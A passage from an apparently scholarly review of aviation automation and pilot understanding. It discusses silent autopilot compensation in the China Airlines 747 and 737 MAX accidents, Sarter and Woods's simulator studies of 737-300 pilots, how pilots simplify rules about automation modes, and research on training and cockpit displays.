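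Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that explanations such as "complacency" replace one label with another and are hard to prove wrong. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that experiments have supported predictions based on such concepts. Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different uses of the word "complacency". An experimenter can vary the automation's reliability and the number of competing tasks, and measure whether people check less often. But an accident investigator usually has only the outcome to go on, as Jarvis points out about reports that describe monitoring as "insufficient".

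### Scanning habits, knowledge and complexity

Eye-tracking research has not identified a good scan that pilots could be taught, which suggests that poor scanning is not the main problem. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) searched the literature for such a scan in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*. They found that pilots in the same study sometimes differed by a factor of two or more in how long they looked at a display. In a study of manual approaches in an A320, the four best pilots spent more time on the attitude display than the other 16. But in a study of ten Boeing 737 pilots flying approaches on automatic systems, the five who wrongly continued to land looked at it more than the other five.

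Like Zaal and colleagues, Mumaw and colleagues conclude that a pilot's understanding guides monitoring better than a fixed scan does. In interviews, ten highly experienced pilots described how they used their understanding of the flight to predict particular values and decide which display to check. A pilot who expects the automation to switch to path mode as the aircraft nears its planned descent path knows when to look and what would indicate a problem.

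In *VINTHEC II Final Technical Report*, Zon, Neary and colleagues (2003) say that modern displays have disrupted pilots' traditional scanning patterns, so crews now depend more on an accurate mental model of the automation. The nine 747 pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing fit this explanation well. Those who never looked may fit it too, because a pilot who doesn't know that a new cruise altitude can change the mode has no reason to check.

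Gaps in pilots' knowledge are hard to separate from the complexity of the system, because a manufacturer could blame a gap on too little training while an airline blames the same gap on too much complexity. The pilots in Diez and colleagues' study did worst on vertical navigation, the most complicated part of the automation and the part that requires the most learning. Woods and Sarter regard such problems as a symptom of the whole system's complexity, and warn against fixing each one with another bulletin or checklist item. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that the manufacturers were "building a system that takes more time than we have for training people".

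The 747 experiment could not settle this because every pilot flew with the same automation and displays. A better test would divide similar pilots into four groups. One would receive extra teaching on vertical navigation, another would fly with a display warning that the aircraft was not going to descend, a third would have both, and the fourth neither. If teaching alone produced nearly all the improvement, missing knowledge would be the better explanation. If the display worked just as well for pilots without the extra teaching, the original annunciation had been too demanding.

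In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used a field survey of pilots rather than a simulator study. The pilots' answers fitted well with the view that people and their equipment share the work of making sense of events. This supports looking beyond the individual pilot, but the survey relied on surprises that pilots had noticed and could remember. It could not include a pilot who saw the mode displayed, did not recognise that it was wrong, and landed without finding out.

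## Automation that compensates silently until it reaches its limit

Automation compensates silently when it counteracts a growing disturbance without telling the operator. Flight crews usually discover a problem when it changes the aircraft's altitude, speed or bank angle, but an autopilot is designed to prevent those changes. The instruments that pilots watch most closely therefore look normal until the autopilot cannot correct any further.

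### Why good control hides trouble

Suppose a controller has to keep a displayed value, such as a bank angle, on target. Let x be the deviation from the target, d the disturbance pushing the value away, and u the controller's effort in the opposite direction. A simple version is

x′ = d − u,  u = 2x + ∫x dt.

In the first equation, the displayed value moves whenever the disturbance and the effort differ. The second equation is the controller's rule. Its first term responds to the current deviation. The integral term adds up past deviations, so the effort keeps growing as long as the value stays on one side of the target.

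Suppose the disturbance now grows from zero by 0.1 units a second, and the controller has a limit of 10 units. Within a few seconds x settles at 0.1, because a constant deviation of 0.1 makes the integral term grow by 0.1 units a second, as fast as the disturbance.

| Time | Disturbance | Control effort | Displayed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 6 | 0.1 |
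| 100 seconds | 10 | 10 (limit) | 0.1 |
| 110 seconds | 11 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 120 seconds | 12 | 10 | 20.1 |

An operator watching the displayed value sees almost no change for 100 seconds. Ten seconds later the deviation is about 50 times larger, and it grows faster every second. The operator could have seen the trend throughout by watching the control effort. A signal set at 6 units of effort, or 60 percent of the limit, would come at 60 seconds, 40 seconds before the automation reaches its limit.

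A controller without the integral term would be easier to follow. Its effort could grow only if the deviation grew too, so the displayed value would be about 3 units off target after 60 seconds and 5 units off after 100. The integral term improves control by preventing this growing deviation, which would have shown the operator that the effort was increasing.

### The China Airlines 747

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 with 274 people aboard was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft right, so the autopilot turned the control wheel left. It could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees, and it could not use the rudder, the tail surface pilots use to counter uneven thrust. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives the flight recorder data for the minutes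 before the captain disconnected the autopilot.

| Seconds before disconnection | Control wheel | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 100 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 67 | 22.9° left (autopilot's limit) | 3° left |
| 52 | At the limit | Level |
| 17 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 0 | 20° left | 64° right |

The real autopilot was more complicated than the model, but the pattern was the same. The wheel's deflection more than tripled while the bank angle barely changed. The heading had changed by only about 4 degrees by then, too little for a pilot to notice easily. The aircraft then rolled over and dived, and the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured, and the aircraft had lost large parts of its tail surfaces.

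According to the NTSB, the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the control wheel would have shown the situation getting worse, and the captain did not normally include it in his scan. The autopilot's correction also made the aircraft fly slightly sideways, which added drag and further reduced the airspeed the captain was concentrating on.

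Norman used this accident as his first example of silent compensation, but his account leaves out how much the crew knew. He writes that they did not have enough time to determine the cause once the autopilot reached its limit. But the captain had watched the flight engineer try to revive the engine, and the first officer had warned him about the airspeed. He evidently did not know how much correction the autopilot was applying or how little more it could apply.

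Silent compensation explains only the first part of the accident. For about 50 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, his attitude display showed a growing bank to the right, directly beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. The NTSB found that the probable cause was his preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that overreliance on the autopilot contributed. His training had also covered this situation. The procedure in Boeing's manual was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disengage the autopilot, and following it would have made him look at the wheel.

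### The bumpy transfer of control

Woods and Sarter use the term "bumpy transfer of control" for cases where a crew takes over late or unprepared and the aircraft departs sharply from its path. In the model, an operator who switches off the controller after 90 seconds removes 9 units of correction at once, and the displayed value starts to move at 9 units a second. To prevent this, the operator would have to apply 9 units immediately in the right direction, although the display has not shown that any correction was needed. Switching off after 20 seconds would have removed only 2 units.

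On the 747, the wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds of disconnection, which removed the autopilot's correction. It then turned as far as 59 degrees to the right, the direction the aircraft was already rolling. In the 33 seconds after disconnection, the aircraft lost more than 10,000 feet. The captain and first officer both thought their attitude displays had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of this and concluded that the pilots had become disoriented and could not believe what they saw.

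A pilot could turn the wheel much further than the autopilot could, and could also use the rudder, which the autopilot could not. The rudder was powerful enough to balance the loss of an outer engine, so an early takeover would have been routine. The NTSB notes that crews on two previous flights had lost power on the same engine and continued without further trouble.

### A turned wheel and a silent captain

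Norman also describes a fuel leak that a captain reported to NASA's voluntary incident reporting system in 1987. The aircraft had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer, who looked after the fuel, was supplying all three engines from one tank but saw the level falling in another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, which confirmed a fuel imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

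The autopilot had been correcting this imbalance by turning the wheel in full view of all three crew members, but none of them noticed until the fuel gauge gave them a reason to look around. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the original report. One trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that the turned wheel is easy to miss even for someone who knows what it can mean.

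Another of Norman's cases, which involved no automation, is the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The captain died, and seven other people, including the first officer, were seriously injured. The first officer had made nearly all the required calls about the approach, and the captain had answered none of them. The captain was apparently incapacitated, but he was also the airline's president, had recently hired the first officer, and rarely answered such calls anyway, so the first officer did not take his silence as a warning. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study that Norman cites, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice and correct the situation, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

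### The autopilot and the first officer

Norman asks readers to imagine a captain handing control either to an autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. In both cases, the captain is no longer flying. If fuel leaks from one wing, the autopilot silently turns the wheel further. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", which would give the captain a reason to investigate even though it doesn't identify the leak. In the real incident, the second officer's comment about the fuel gauge alerted the captain in this way before anyone understood the problem.

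Norman concludes that missing feedback is at fault, not automation. The Cape Cod crash partly supports him, because it shows that people can fail to keep each other informed even without automation. But it does not show that automation was harmless in the other two cases. A first officer flying by hand notices the growing correction because he has to apply it himself. The NTSB similarly thought that the China Airlines captain would probably have been more alert to the growing forces if he had taken the controls when the trouble began.

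Flying by hand gives pilots feedback as a side effect, and automation removes it unless a designer puts it back. Norman explains that designers often leave it out because the automation works without it, so the job seems finished. In two of his three cases, feedback was missing because a machine had taken over the work that used to provide it, so his argument is better as advice on what to fix than as an account of the cause.

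The thought experiment also depends on a talkative first officer. Pilots can correct a growing problem without mentioning it, especially when they are overloaded, and a colleague may be slow to question their silence. It would be fairer to compare an autopilot with a crew who have learned to comment on what they are doing. Norman himself attributes such conversation to experienced crews who work well together, and he planned a formal experiment to test the comparison.

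### Less intelligent or more?

Norman argues that automation should be either less intelligent or more intelligent, because he considers the level in between the worst. None of his cases tests this directly, because he doesn't compare the same crew using simpler and more intelligent automation.

Making automation less capable can make it easier to follow, but this has serious drawbacks. The controller without an integral term leaves a visible error, so the operator can see trouble coming, but it also flies less accurately all the time. Removing the autopilot altogether would give pilots more feedback but also more work, and Norman himself credits automation with reducing workload and making flying safer.

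Making the automation more capable may not help either. If the model's controller had a limit of 20 units instead of 10, it would hide the same disturbance for 200 seconds instead of 100, and the operator would then face a disturbance twice as large. An autopilot that could use the 747's rudder might have prevented that accident, but it could also have hidden a worse problem on another flight.

Norman mainly wants more intelligent automation to detect and report when it is working unusually hard. He concedes that any competent programmer could write a monitor for one known problem, such as excessive wheel deflection, but the general case was much harder. To recognise the fuel leak, a computer would need the information that one tank should not be emptying while the engines drew from another. It would then have to alert the crew without annoying them, and in 1989 nobody knew how to make a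 machine do this as naturally as a colleague does.

He returned to the problem in *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk about self-driving cars. By then he favoured full automation once it was possible, and considered partial automation the dangerous stage because people stop paying attention to a system that nearly always works. Drivers may have only one or two seconds to recover, whereas pilots may have several minutes. He wanted cars to signal when the automation was nearing its limits, but warned that too many signals would be worse than too few. In 1989 he had emphasised feedback, but by 2014 he also considered the amount of automation important.

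### Why one alarm threshold is not enough

A simple monitor for control effort could sound an alarm at a fixed percentage of the autopilot's limit, such as 60 percent. On the 747, that was about 14 degrees of wheel. The wheel passed this point between 100 and 130 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, and at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit. An alarm might well have prevented the accident if the captain had understood it and turned his attention from the airspeed.

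The same threshold would give less warning of faster disturbances. In the model, the warning time is the remaining 4 units divided by the rate of growth, which gives 400 seconds at 0.01 units a second, 40 seconds at 0.1, and 4 seconds at 1. For a fast disturbance, the designer would have to set the threshold much lower. But turbulence can also briefly demand large corrections, so a low threshold would produce frequent false alarms, and pilots would learn to ignore them.

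In 1998, twenty years before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, Woods and Sarter concluded that designers often set single thresholds too early or too late. They preferred feedback that grows in stages. They also warned against a sound that plays whenever the automation adjusts the trim, since most adjustments are normal. They wanted crews to be warned when the automation is having difficulty, when it is taking extreme action, or when two agents are competing to move the same flight surface.

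### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time to measure the angle at which air meets the wing. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor made the nose seem dangerously high, so MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

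Barshi and colleagues reconstruct the Lion Air flight from the crew's point of view. At takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and it continued throughout the flight. Alerts then showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit were giving different altitudes and airspeeds. The crew had to work out which side was right, while the noise and the apparent threat of a stall made it harder to think.

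MCAS could act only with the wing flaps up, so the crew unknowingly armed it when they retracted the flaps. After it first pushed the nose down, the captain had the flaps partly extended again, which kept MCAS from acting. Barshi and colleagues say the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed there. But the crew didn't know about MCAS, so they had no reason to connect it with the flaps. The flaps went up again, and the published cockpit transcript contains no discussion of why.

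The captain then used the trim switch on his control column to undo each of 21 nose-down movements, without mentioning it. He may not have been fully aware of how much he was trimming, and the first officer may not have known about it at all. When the captain asked him to take over, the aircraft was correctly trimmed and flying normally. The first officer did not trim enough to counter the next nose-down movements, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

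In this crash, the captain silently compensated for a disturbance caused by the automation. He kept the aircraft so close to its normal path that the first officer saw little sign of his effort, and the handover was as bumpy as any from an autopilot. This supports Norman's view that silence can be dangerous whether a human or an autopilot is flying. It also weakens his thought experiment, because here a human pilot made repeated corrections without mentioning them.

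### Hiding a disturbance and creating one

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), use the 737 MAX as their main example of a more general risk. Automation is wrong, in their sense, when its actions fit its model of the world but not the actual world. It is strong when it has a lot of authority, and silent when people cannot easily see what it is doing. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down for ten seconds, stop, and start again five seconds later for as long as a false sensor reading continued.

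These terms separate how much automation can do from how well it keeps people informed, which Norman's word "intelligence" combines. MCAS followed fairly simple rules, but it had enough authority to overpower the crew. It also differed from the China Airlines autopilot in a way that matters to anyone who has to take over.

| | Automation hides a disturbance | Automation acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
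| Example | China Airlines 747 | Lion Air 737 MAX |
| Original fault | Failed engine | False sensor reading |
| Automation's action | Appropriate but limited | Harmful |
| Effect of switching it off | Exposes the crew to the full disturbance | Stops further harm but leaves existing effects |

From the pilot's seat, a roll caused by the autopilot can look much the same as one the autopilot is opposing. In 1992, the NTSB warned that faults in Boeing 747 autopilots could cause a slow roll, which a crew in cruise might not notice in time. Switching off a faulty autopilot would remove the cause of the roll, but on the China Airlines flight, switching off the autopilot removed the only thing opposing the roll, so the crew needed to have their own correction ready.

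A display of control effort could show a crew that the automation was making an unusually large correction, but not whether the correction was needed. To judge that, the crew would need independent evidence, such as a second sensor. The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but Dekker and Woods report that an alert for disagreement between them did not work on 80 percent of the fleet.

Some engineers regard the MAX crashes as a basic design failure that ordinary sensor redundancy would have prevented, and they are probably right about this particular cause. But Dekker and Woods argue that treating each accident separately misses the general risk, because designers cannot foresee every way a machine's model may differ from the world. They want risk analyses and testing to treat strong, silent automation that misbehaves as a major type of failure in its own right.

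The crash of a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 near Jakarta on 9 January 2021 supports their objection, because bad data affected a safeguard. According to the investigators' findings in AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021, lost height*, the autothrottle tried to reduce thrust, but friction held the right thrust lever in place. The left lever moved further back to compensate, making the thrust increasingly uneven. The aircraft rolled left while the control wheel was turned to the right.

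The aircraft had a monitor that was supposed to disengage the autothrottle when the thrust became too uneven. According to FlightGlobal, the monitor relied on the position of the spoilers, wing panels that help control roll, and investigators believed a false spoiler signal had kept it from working as intended. All 62 people aboard died. Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya air crash* reports that a bank-angle warning sounded at 37 degrees, less than 30 seconds before the flight recorder stopped. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the pilots had had enough time to notice the uneven levers. Like the 747's wheel, the levers were visible in the cockpit, but the pilots had to look at them to see the problem.

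Barshi concludes from Dekker and Woods that designers can't guarantee that automation is never wrong, so if they make it strong, they should at least make sure it isn't silent. This might have saved the Lion Air flight. The Ethiopian crew, however, had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it. They switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser pushing the nose down. At the speed the aircraft had reached, the forces on the tail were too great for them to move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. When they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

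## How poor feedback limits what operators learn

Pilots learn much of what they know about automation by flying with it, so weak feedback affects their knowledge as well as what they notice at the time. A pilot whose autopilot silently corrects for uneven fuel, for example, gets no practice in recognising a fuel leak. Over many flights, the events pilots don't see leave gaps in their mental models, which make similar events harder to see.

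### Predict, observe, correct

Operators learn from experience by predicting what the automation will do, observing what it does, and correcting their mental model if the two differ. Norman considers feedback essential for learning how a system responds in different situations. Operators have to see the outcome and enough of its cause to know which belief was wrong.

Pilots could learn about one of the Boeing 737-300's protections in this way. If a pilot selects a rate of climb that the aircraft cannot sustain, the airspeed falls. The autopilot then switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode, which gives up the selected rate to recover the speed. Pilots can learn this rule from a single event, but only if they see the new annunciation. A pilot who notices just that the climb has slowed may blame the weather or the other pilot, and so form a new false belief.

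Pilots who don't know this rule have no reason to check the annunciation the next time they climb steeply, so they will probably miss that transition too. Sarter and Woods point out that weak feedback also keeps pilots from learning how to read the automation's state from the displays they have.

Some displays could lead a careful pilot to learn something false about the automation. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results*, describes a 737 that levels off at an intermediate altitude while vertical navigation is engaged. The display changes to "ALT HOLD", the name of a different mode, and only the thrust annunciation shows that vertical navigation is still engaged. A pilot who believed the "ALT HOLD" label would wrongly conclude that levelling off had ended vertical navigation.

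### What 737 pilots found hard to learn

Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots in a survey to describe surprises and features they didn't understand. Many of the answers describe events that would be hard for anyone to learn from. In 54 reports, the flight management computer rejected data. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for some entries, so a format that worked on one aircraft could fail on the next. The computer responded to a wrong format with "Invalid Entry", so pilots knew they had made a mistake but not how to correct it.

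Nine reports described changes that did not carry over from one page of the computer to another. If a pilot entered a lower speed on the cruise page, the descent page kept the old speed. The pilot saw nothing wrong until the descent began and the aircraft sped up instead of slowing down, which could be long after the entry that caused it. Vertical navigation drew the most reports. Of these, 38 were about its logic and calculations, and in 25 of them the pilots had trouble understanding or anticipating what it did because they could not picture the path it had calculated.

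Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in 15 simulator sessions. The crews had trouble with basics such as entering data almost entirely in the earlier sessions. In the later sessions, their errors and questions involved how the parts of the system worked together. The crews had learned "recipes" for standard tasks, but many still had trouble in new or complicated situations.

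Pairing pilots with different backgrounds interfered with this learning. In six of the ten crews, one pilot had flown a glass cockpit before and the other had not. The experienced pilots had to wait while the newcomers worked through the basics, and the newcomers sometimes kept questions to themselves because they felt they were slowing the training down.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

The survey could only collect problems that pilots had noticed, so Sarter and Woods designed an experiment to reveal problems pilots had missed. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and averaged 1,011 hours in glass cockpits. The other six had no glass cockpit experience and were about to finish their simulator training for the aircraft.

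An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers had placed tasks and failures throughout the flight, and an observer recorded how the pilot handled them. During quiet periods, the pilot also answered questions about what the automation would do next or in a hypothetical situation. The simulation kept running, so pilots had to use their knowledge while flying.

Fewer than 30 percent of the pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 70 percent had trouble with each of these seven:

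- aborting a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on
- predicting the mode annunciations during the takeoff roll
- knowing when the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, becomes available
- disengaging the approach mode after the aircraft has locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway
- explaining how vertical navigation controls speed in its two types of descent
- saying where each type of descent ends
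- describing what happens if the glideslope, the beam that gives vertical guidance, fails above or below 1,500 feet

The 70 percent figure depends on a strict standard. Twelve of the 20 pilots knew where one type of descent ended and nine knew where the other did, so a pilot apparently had to know both to pass. The figures for the glideslope question fit a group of 13 better than one of 20, which suggests that some pilots never answered it. Even so, seven pilots knew no way to disengage the approach mode, which a crew might have to do at once in an emergency, such as when a controller tells them to turn away from other traffic. Another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not.

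The clearest result concerns aborted takeoffs. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back and lets go, they move forward again, so the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle first. Above 64 knots, the autothrottle no longer moves the levers, so the pilot only has to pull them back.

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how to abort at 40 knots. Sixteen left out the autothrottle. The other four gave the right action, but only three gave the right reason. The fourth thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

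A companion paper in the same volume reports that 65 percent of the pilots were unaware that the autothrottle controlled the thrust. This is compatible with the total of 16 pilots. Thirteen (65 percent) did not understand what the autothrottle was doing, and three more understood it but did not apply this knowledge.

The pilots only described this procedure, and some might have done better in practice. A pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them push forward, and some pilots argued afterwards that they could hold the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who didn't expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them.

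### What experience taught

Sarter and Woods found major differences between experienced pilots and trainees on only three tasks, shown in the first three rows of this table. The last row, on forgotten mode selections, comes from a separate part of their analysis.

| Difficulty | Trainees (6) | Experienced pilots (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Using lateral navigation to follow a line away from a radio beacon | 6 | 7 |
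| Predicting the effect of too steep a climb in vertical speed mode | 6 | 5 |
| Programming an intermediate descent during cruise | 5 | 0 |
| Forgetting at least once to activate a mode after entering a target | 5 | 2 |

Experience also helped pilots choose modes to suit the situation. Near the ground, the experienced pilots used the simpler modes on the mode control panel, which required less time looking down. At 29,000 feet, where they had time to program a descent, most used the flight management computer. They had therefore learned more from a thousand hours of flying than the three tasks showed. With only six trainees, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit of experience on the other tasks.

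These improvements fit the learning loop fairly well. A pilot who forgets to activate a mode finds out within seconds or minutes, because the aircraft doesn't respond. The same pilot could fly for years without having to abort a takeoff at 40 knots. But this comparison can't separate the effect of poor feedback from the effect of rarity, because the events that pilots handled badly were both hard to follow and rare, and even a good display can't help pilots learn from an event they have never experienced.

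### Knowing a rule without using it

The three pilots who understood the autothrottle but left it out of their answer had inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not apply when needed. Sarter and Woods had seen the same thing in training. A pilot could describe what the autothrottle did during a normal takeoff and climb, but then have difficulty applying this to an aborted takeoff.

Pilots with inert knowledge can pass a written test and still fail to use what they know in the cockpit. Inert knowledge also limits how much another bulletin or manual page can help. Sarter and Woods recommended teaching each fact in the situations where pilots would need it, and giving them practice in moving between modes.

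Better feedback can prompt a pilot to use knowledge that would otherwise stay inert. An Airbus A320 pilot quoted in *A Second Interview Excerpt* says he sometimes forgets he is in heading mode when a controller tells him to climb. He pushes a knob to start the climb, but in heading mode he has to pull it. About thirty seconds later he wonders why the aircraft isn't climbing, looks at the mode annunciation and realises his mistake. He knows the rule but remembers it only after the aircraft has failed to climb, and repeated feedback has evidently not stopped him from making the same mistake.

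### How exceptions drop out of a rule

Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, tried to explain why pilots had particular gaps in their knowledge. He listed 44 rules governing transitions for just four of the 737's modes, and estimated that a pilot might have to remember one or two hundred rules for the whole aircraft. He proposed that pilots remember many of these rules in a simplified form, and that the form depends on how often they meet each condition.

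The rule for engaging altitude hold, which keeps the aircraft at its present altitude, is a good example:

button pressed AND glideslope mode not engaged → altitude hold engages

Pilots use this rule several times on a normal flight, nearly always when the glideslope mode is off. The second condition makes no difference on these occasions, so it gradually drops out of memory and leaves a simpler rule:

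button pressed → altitude hold engages

The simpler rule works until a controller asks the crew to level off during the final approach. The pilot then presses the button repeatedly and nothing happens, because the pilot must first disengage the approach mode, which takes several more steps. Five pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment made this kind of error when they said that selecting another vertical mode, such as altitude hold, would disengage the approach mode.

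Javaux called this process frequential simplification. He also described inferential simplification, in which pilots extend a pattern from familiar modes to a similar one. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels the aircraft off as it nears the selected altitude, and pilots may assume the go-around mode always does the same. But if the selected altitude is less than about 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around begins, the autopilot may climb through it. Pilots have little chance to discover this exception because go-arounds are rare and the selected altitude is usually high enough.

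Forgetting such exceptions is often efficient, since the simpler rule is easier to remember and nearly always right. It becomes dangerous when the exception matters a lot, as in a climb towards other traffic. Aborted takeoffs also fit this pattern. According to Javaux, pilots usually practise them at high speed, where stopping is hardest and they don't need to disconnect the autothrottle separately.

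The evidence for this account is suggestive but limited. Javaux already knew most of the errors he was explaining, and his frequencies came from instructors' estimates, some of them from instructors who rarely flew with passengers. But he also predicted some errors that nobody had reported, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena confirmed them. He described the results as preliminary and planned to test them with questionnaires and simulator experiments. He later developed the approach in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (Javaux, 2002), whose subtitle attributes users' knowledge of a system to implicit learning, or learning without deliberate study.

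Feedback matters here because pilots can only learn from the exceptions they notice. Suppose an exception occurs on one flight in 50. The chance that a pilot never meets it in 100 flights is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent.

If the pilot notices only a fifth of these exceptions, the chance of noticing one on any given flight falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 250. The chance of never noticing one in 100 flights is then

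0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67, or 67 percent.

The pilot would need about 500 flights to bring this back down to 13 percent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a pilot is equally likely to notice the exception each time. Some pilots may rarely look in the right place at the right moment and could miss it for much longer. Noticing it once may not be enough, since the pilot still has to work out the cause and remember it.

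### Leaving the rest to the job

Airlines have often relied on pilots to fill gaps in their knowledge after training. The check flight at the end of the 737-300 course that Sarter and Woods observed covered tasks such as entering a flight plan and installing an approach. A pilot could do all of these without understanding how the modes interact.

In 2000, Mumaw, who then worked for Boeing, listed several barriers to pilots becoming experts. Training for a new aircraft covered only the basics of the automation and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. It focused on how to carry out tasks and did not explain why the automation behaved as it did or when to use each mode. On the job, pilots got too little feedback on the automation's state, could not see its underlying structure and had no teacher. The system was also so complex that its behaviour could seem inconsistent.

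Boeing set out to give pilots a "simple but complete" mental model. It began writing material for the 757 and 767 that linked common tasks to the modes involved, and those modes to more general principles. Mumaw also called for new cockpit displays, though Boeing, as the manufacturer, had an obvious interest in treating its customers' confusion as a training problem. He expected the displays to take longer, and most aircraft already in service would keep their old ones.

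Pilots can't always find the missing rules in the operations manual, either. When Javaux compiled his 44 rules, he found that the aircraft's manual was sometimes incomplete, incoherent or wrong. For instance, the conditions that end vertical speed mode were not in the sections about that mode. He needed a maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions to complete the list, and few working pilots would have time for that.

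Pilots also protect themselves in ways that limit what they learn. In the survey and training studies, they tended to rely on a few familiar methods and switched to the mode control panel when the flight management computer became confusing. This is usually the safe choice, but they never find out what the computer would have done or why it confused them. Sherry, Feary and colleagues add in *Autopilot Tutor* that many airlines prohibited functions they considered too complex or taught only a limited use of them. Those policies reduce the immediate chance of an error but also make pilots less likely to come to understand the functions.

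Training has continued to draw similar criticism. A 2014 guide quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020) blames poor understanding of automation partly on training that favours correct "button pushing" over accurate mental models. Bender (2025) found that instrument flight instructors tend to teach automation inconsistently, and recommended dedicated lessons and more time using it in a simulator or in flight. Lutat (2024), in *Don't Let the Autoflight Bring You Down*, uses NASA's collection of incident reports to argue that many pilots are still working out how their automation behaves while they are flying. Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how common this is, but they do show that the problem continued after the first glass cockpits.

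### Gaps that pilots don't know about

People can work around a gap in their knowledge if they know about it, by asking a colleague or avoiding the feature. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment were surprised to learn that they had a gap. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said. Sarter and Woods called this mismatch between confidence and knowledge "miscalibration".

Weak feedback can make pilots overconfident because an unnoticed error feels the same as a success. A pilot who believes the simplified altitude hold rule will see it work on hundreds of flights. Each success strengthens the pilot's confidence in the rule without testing the condition it leaves out.

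In the earlier survey, 79 percent of pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the 737-300 agreed that its automation still surprised them, compared with fewer than half of those with more hours. Hutchins and colleagues likewise found that 757 and 767 pilots felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience. Some of this confidence is justified, since the experienced pilots in the simulator did better on several tasks. But they still had more problems, and more serious ones, than Sarter and Woods had expected from the survey.

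That comparison is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because the survey and the experiment involved different pilots and covered different things. The experiment also focused on difficult situations, which pilots might not have had in mind when filling in the questionnaire. A direct test would be to ask pilots how sure they were of each answer, then compare their confidence with their accuracy.

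Overconfidence also makes incident reports less complete, because pilots are unlikely to report gaps in their knowledge that they don't know about. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie et al., 1998) cites an analysis of 184 automation surprises that US crews reported between 1990 and 1994. The analysts attributed only 18 percent to insufficient knowledge of the equipment, but the true share may be higher.

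### Attempts to correct the model

Feary and colleagues tested whether training and a better display would help by comparing three groups of airline pilots flying a complete trip in an MD-11 simulator. One group took a training programme on the logic of vertical guidance before the flight. Another took the same programme and flew with a new mode display, which described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming its control modes. The pilots who took the training performed better than those who did not, and those who also had the new display performed best.

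This is good evidence that training can reduce pilots' difficulties with vertical guidance. It also suggests that a better display can help pilots who have had the training. No group had the display without the training, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much the display would help by itself.

It also leaves open whether the display improved the pilots' mental models. They had it in front of them throughout the test flight, so they may have performed better just by reading it, without understanding the automation any better, though that could be enough for safety. To find out whether the pilots had learned anything, researchers would have to remove the display and see whether they could still predict what the automation would do. They would also have to repeat the test months later, because a gain measured right after training might fade.

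The Autopilot Tutor that Sherry and colleagues designed comes closer to a test of learning. It is a computer program in which pilots carry out air traffic control instructions on a simulated panel. Labels beside the controls show what each one will do at that moment, and the program corrects mistakes immediately. As the pilot improves, the program gradually removes the labels until the panel looks like the one in the aircraft. Pilots could use it again between flights to practise rules they had started to forget through lack of use. The design is promising, but the paper reports no results from the experiment that Sherry and colleagues planned, which would compare the tutor with ordinary manuals.

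### How long wrong models last

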